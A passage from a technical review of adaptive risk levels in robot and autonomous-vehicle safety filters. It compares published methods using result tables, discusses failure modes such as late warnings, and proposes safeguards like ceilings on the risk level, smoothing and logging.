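The crowd filter of Wang and colleagues also raises the risk level when needed. At each step, it starts with $\alpha$ near zero and increases it only until at least one action satisfies the constraint or $\alpha$ reaches a ceiling, so the level stays low in open space and rises in a tight crowd. The filter also increases the required distance from an approaching obstacle, by up to 41% if the obstacle is heading straight for the robot, so that the robot turns away earlier.

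Wang and colleagues simulated a robot among five moving obstacles that made no attempt to avoid it.

| Level | Larger distance when approaching | Reached goal | Collided | No permitted action at some step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | yes | 68.1% | 0.7% | 31.1% |
| Fixed at 0.99 | yes | 74.1% | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| Adaptive | yes | 91.7% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Adaptive | no | 85.9% | 13.3% | 0% |

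The adaptive filter collided about eight times as often as the strict one. But this comparison makes the strict filter look safer than it is, because the 31% of runs in which it found no permitted action are not counted as collisions. A real robot must still do something when no action is permitted, and an obstacle may keep approaching. The last row shows that adapting the level without the larger distance more than doubled the collision rate.

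Wang and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the guarantee for the maximum risk level even as the level changes, because raising the level never rules out an action that was already permitted. But their maximum was 0.5, which only limits the probability of a violation at the next step to 50%, or about 21% for normally distributed errors. The robot takes ten steps a second, so its low collision rate is due mostly to how the filter behaves in practice rather than to the guarantee.

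In *DiffCVaR*, the same five researchers call their earlier rule heuristic and hard to tune for complex crowds. They replace it with a neural network that picks a risk level and a safety margin for each obstacle. A filter then enforces the constraint at the chosen levels. They point out that learned policies can get worse in denser crowds or among people who behave in new ways, which is when a good choice of level matters most.

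### Trial and error among trained policies

A robot can also find a suitable level by trying several. Zeng and Dixit treat their trained policies as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. In every round, the robot uses the policy with the highest optimistic score,

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2vL}{N}} + \frac{3BL}{N},$$

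where $\hat\mu$ is the policy's average reward so far, $v$ is the variance of that reward, $N$ is the number of rounds it has had and $B$ is the range of possible rewards. The factor $L$ grows slowly with the number of rounds. The last two terms are large for policies with few rounds, which ensures that each gets a trial.

The real four-legged robot chose among three policies, one risk-neutral and two with risk levels of 0.05 and 0.25, in seven trials on each surface. Within about two minutes, it settled on the risk-neutral policy on flat ground and the 0.25 policy on the ramp. On turf with hidden cones, it discarded the 0.05 policy and split its choices almost evenly between the other two.

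Yet a risk level of 0.05 had the highest success rate on turf, at 85%. If success depended only on the final mix of choices, the success rate would be about 58%. The robot discarded the safest policy because it compared reward per round, and each round lasted only ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds.

| Policy on turf | Reward per second | Average time upright (s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 77.0 | 78 |
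| 0.25 | 1.14 | 59.2 | 67 |
| Risk-neutral | 1.09 | 64.2 | 70 |

The cautious policy collects the least reward per second but the most over a whole trial, because the robot keeps walking for longer. A round of 0.2 seconds doesn't include the reward that a robot loses after a fall. A stumble may also begin under one policy and end under the next, in which case it is attributed to the second policy.

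Longer rounds would correct this ranking, but the robot would still compare averages. It would be making a risk-neutral choice among policies that the designer trained to be risk-averse, and could discard a safe policy for being slow. Two minutes of walking is also too short to distinguish a policy that injures someone once in 10,000 runs from one that never does, so the robot would choose whichever is faster.

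Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method ignores risk and assumes stable average rewards. After a long walk on flat ground, the old averages could keep the robot on an unsuitable policy when it reaches a slope. They suggest averaging only recent rounds, which adds another setting to tune. A designer can reduce the danger by letting the robot choose by reward only among policies that have already met the cost limit on every expected surface.

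### A budget of bad steps

In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) switch between two safety filters instead of moving $\alpha$ gradually. The normal filter treats measured positions as exact. The cautious filter samples possible positions of the car and the pedestrians and constrains CVaR at a level of 0.05. At every step, a monitor checks how far the chosen action exceeds the minimum safety condition and counts the step as bad if the surplus is below a margin $\delta$. The cautious filter can take over once $M$ of the last $W$ steps are bad.

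Under this budget, each good step adds at least $\delta$ to a safety value, and each bad step removes a limited amount. Chang and colleagues allow one bad step in each window of five and set $\delta = 1$. Four good steps can then make up for a loss of up to 3.8 (not 4, because earlier gains fade slightly). A window that starts in a safe state and contains at most one bad step therefore also ends in a safe state. The 3.8 limit on the loss implies a control step of about 0.02 seconds, so the window lasts only about a tenth of a second.

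The paper tests two triggers. One switches as soon as the budget is used up, while the other switches only if the normal filter also finds no solution. The table gives results for 300 simulated runs with three pedestrians, whose measured positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian.

| Filter | Success | Average closest distance (m) | Computing time per step (ms) |
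|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 67% | 6.3 | 22 |
| Cautious only | 98% | 11.3 | 56 |
| Switch if no solution | 94% | 7.1 | 24 |
| Switch on budget alone | 96% | 8.3 | 26 |
| Adaptive level | 84% | 7.3 | 77 |

In a wider set of scenarios, the cautious filter was active in about 1% of steps with the first trigger and 3% with the second. This is the best evidence here that a vehicle can use the cautious filter only when it is needed. With 300 runs, the second trigger's 96% success rate and constant caution's 98% are too close to tell apart. The first trigger is more doubtful because it failed in 6% of runs, compared with 2% for constant caution.

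The last row is a weak test of adaptive levels. Chang and colleagues based its method on that of Wang and colleagues but left out the larger distance for approaching obstacles. They also list its levels as 0.01 to 0.50, in a formula that averages the worst $1 - \epsilon$ of outcomes. If their software followed the formula, the baseline averaged the worst 50% to 99% of outcomes and was much less cautious than it appears from the listed levels.

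A budget can't help if the sensors miss a pedestrian completely, because every step then looks good. Chang and colleagues also note that switching can't guarantee recovery once the car has left the safe set, for instance when it is too close to stop in time.

### Acting on the worst plausible weighting

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* avoids warning signals by treating the right attitude to risk as unknown. For every action, a critic predicts 64 quantiles of the return. Equal weights $w_k$ on these quantiles $z_k$ give the risk-neutral value. An imaginary adversary then shifts weight towards the low quantiles, subject to

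$$\sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k \ln(64\,w_k) \le \rho ,$$

and the vehicle takes the action with the highest value after this shift. The worst weights are proportional to $e^{-\lambda z_k}$, where a short numerical search finds the $\lambda$ that uses up the allowance $\rho$. The extra computation takes about 12 milliseconds.

The "worst plausible" case can be only slightly worse than the average. For bell-shaped returns, the adversary lowers an action's value by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. The boat used $\rho = 0.005$, which lowers the value by a tenth of a standard deviation, about the same as CVaR at a level of 0.95. A simulated indoor drone used $\rho = 0.0001$, equivalent to a CVaR level of about 0.995. Both vehicles were therefore close to risk-neutral.

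The method also trains the critic with many random weightings, which have less influence as training proceeds. The table compares ways of using the trained critic, tested on 150 layouts for the boat's hardest task and 300 for the drone.

| Weighting in operation | Success, boat | Collisions, boat | Success, drone | Collisions, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible | 86.7% | 13.3% | 84.3% | 7.0% |
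| Best fixed level | 82.7% | 17.3% | 84.0% | 7.5% |
| Distance rule | 80.0% | 20.0% | 75.7% | 5.2% |
| Spread rule | 72.0% | 26.7% | 84.0% | 7.3% |

On the boat, the lead over the best fixed level is six runs out of 150, about one standard error, but the lead over the spread rule is more convincing. On the drone, three of the four choices are nearly tied, and the distance rule has the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate. The new training made a larger difference than the choice of weighting, raising the boat's success rate from 73.3% to 82.7% at a risk-neutral setting.

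The proposed explanation for the boat is that a sensor reading can show an obstacle but not a hidden current, so a rule based on that reading responds to only part of the danger. Acting on the worst weighting avoids relying on such a rule. However, $\rho$ is still fixed, chosen on separate test scenarios, and the method, like CVaR, doesn't account for accidents that the critic never predicts.

### When the warning fails

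The benefit of adapting the risk level depends on detecting danger in time. Suppose one situation in 100 is dangerous, and a robot causes harm in 10% of dangerous situations at a bold level and 1% at a cautious one. Over 100,000 situations, the robot causes 100 accidents if it is always bold and ten if it is always cautious. If it switches to caution in nine out of ten dangerous situations, it causes 19 accidents, ten of them in the situations it missed. The misses are also unlikely to be random, because fog that hides a pedestrian from the planner also hides the pedestrian from a rule that triggers caution based on distance.

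The signal and the risk level can also affect each other. If a rule lowers $\alpha$ as uncertainty rises, the fluctuating estimates that Li and colleagues saw at very low levels could lower $\alpha$ further and leave the car frozen.

Even a correct warning may come too late. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, a robot needs 16 cm of spare distance at a risk level of 0.5 and 41 cm at 0.05. If the level drops from 0.5 to 0.05 while the robot is passing someone, it needs another 25 cm, which it can't gain in a tenth of a second. There may then be no action that satisfies the stricter constraint, whereas a robot that had been cautious from the start would have kept further away.

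A risk level that changes during operation is harder to certify than a fixed one. A tester can evaluate a fixed level by running one policy and measuring its tail cost, but when the level changes, the tester also has to examine the signal and rule that set it and what happens after each change. Training often leaves out such changes because common methods keep one risk level for a whole run. The policy may therefore never have been trained to become cautious halfway through a fast turn.

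Changing the risk level may also invalidate formal guarantees. A bound on CVaR at 0.1 gives little assurance about a run that spent half its time at 0.5, and arbitrary changes of level break the time consistency that nested risk provides. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) proves a bound, for a changing level, on how much more tail cost a learner incurs than one that makes the best decision at every step. The bound grows with the cube root of the total change in the level and the costs, so eight times as much change doubles it. The proof requires convex costs, which rules out most neural-network controllers.

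### Safeguards

A ceiling on $\alpha$ is the most important safeguard. The designer should run a full set of tests with $\alpha$ held at the ceiling and check that the policy still meets the requirement. Because the boat did worse at strict levels, the same tests should also cover the lowest permitted level and sudden changes between the two.

The risk level $\alpha$ should fall quickly and rise slowly. A rule could lower it at once but raise it by at most 10% a second, so returning from 0.05 to 0.25 would take about 17 seconds. This prevents a flickering signal from switching the robot between bold and cautious behaviour. Limiting the percentage change makes sense because equal steps in $\alpha$ have unequal effects. When harm is rarer than $\alpha$, going from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles CVaR, while going from 0.9 to 0.85 raises it by only 6%.

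Increasing a robot's caution too quickly can destabilize its control. *SafeMind* (Zhang, Shu and Mo, 2026) adjusts the caution of a four-legged robot during operation, but keeps the setting within fixed bounds and smooths its changes. Its stability argument holds only if the setting changes more slowly than the control loop acts. Smoothing increases in caution, as well as decreases, also delays the response to danger. When a warning is urgent, switching to a separately tested cautious mode seems safer than moving rapidly through untested levels. A missing or outdated signal should trigger the same switch. The robot also needs a tested fallback, such as controlled braking, for when no action satisfies the constraint.

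Another option is to keep $\alpha$ fixed and change the required margin. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) does this for a car that estimates how another driver will behave. The less certain the estimate, the more clearance the car needs and the more slowly it may reduce that clearance. The car can also move in ways that prompt an informative reaction from the other driver. In 5,000 simulations, it succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings at junctions without lights, with collisions in 1.2% and 1.4%, respectively.

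The extra margin only adds to a fixed minimum, so the original cap on the probability of a violation still applies whenever the car meets the constraint. However, the planner may break the constraint at a penalty, so the cap isn't absolute. The method also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates and assumes that the other driver's character stays the same. Under that assumption, the estimated uncertainty can only shrink, so the margin wouldn't widen again if the driver became aggressive halfway through a merge.

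Finally, the controller should log the following at every change of level:

- the old and new level, and the signal values behind the change
- whether any action satisfied the constraint, and what the robot did if none did
- the software version and any setting chosen by an operator
- the closest distance to a person in the seconds before and after

Engineers can then check how often the risk level reaches its maximum and whether near misses happen while it is high, which would suggest missed warnings. They also need a continuous low-rate record, because a missed warning causes no change in level to log.
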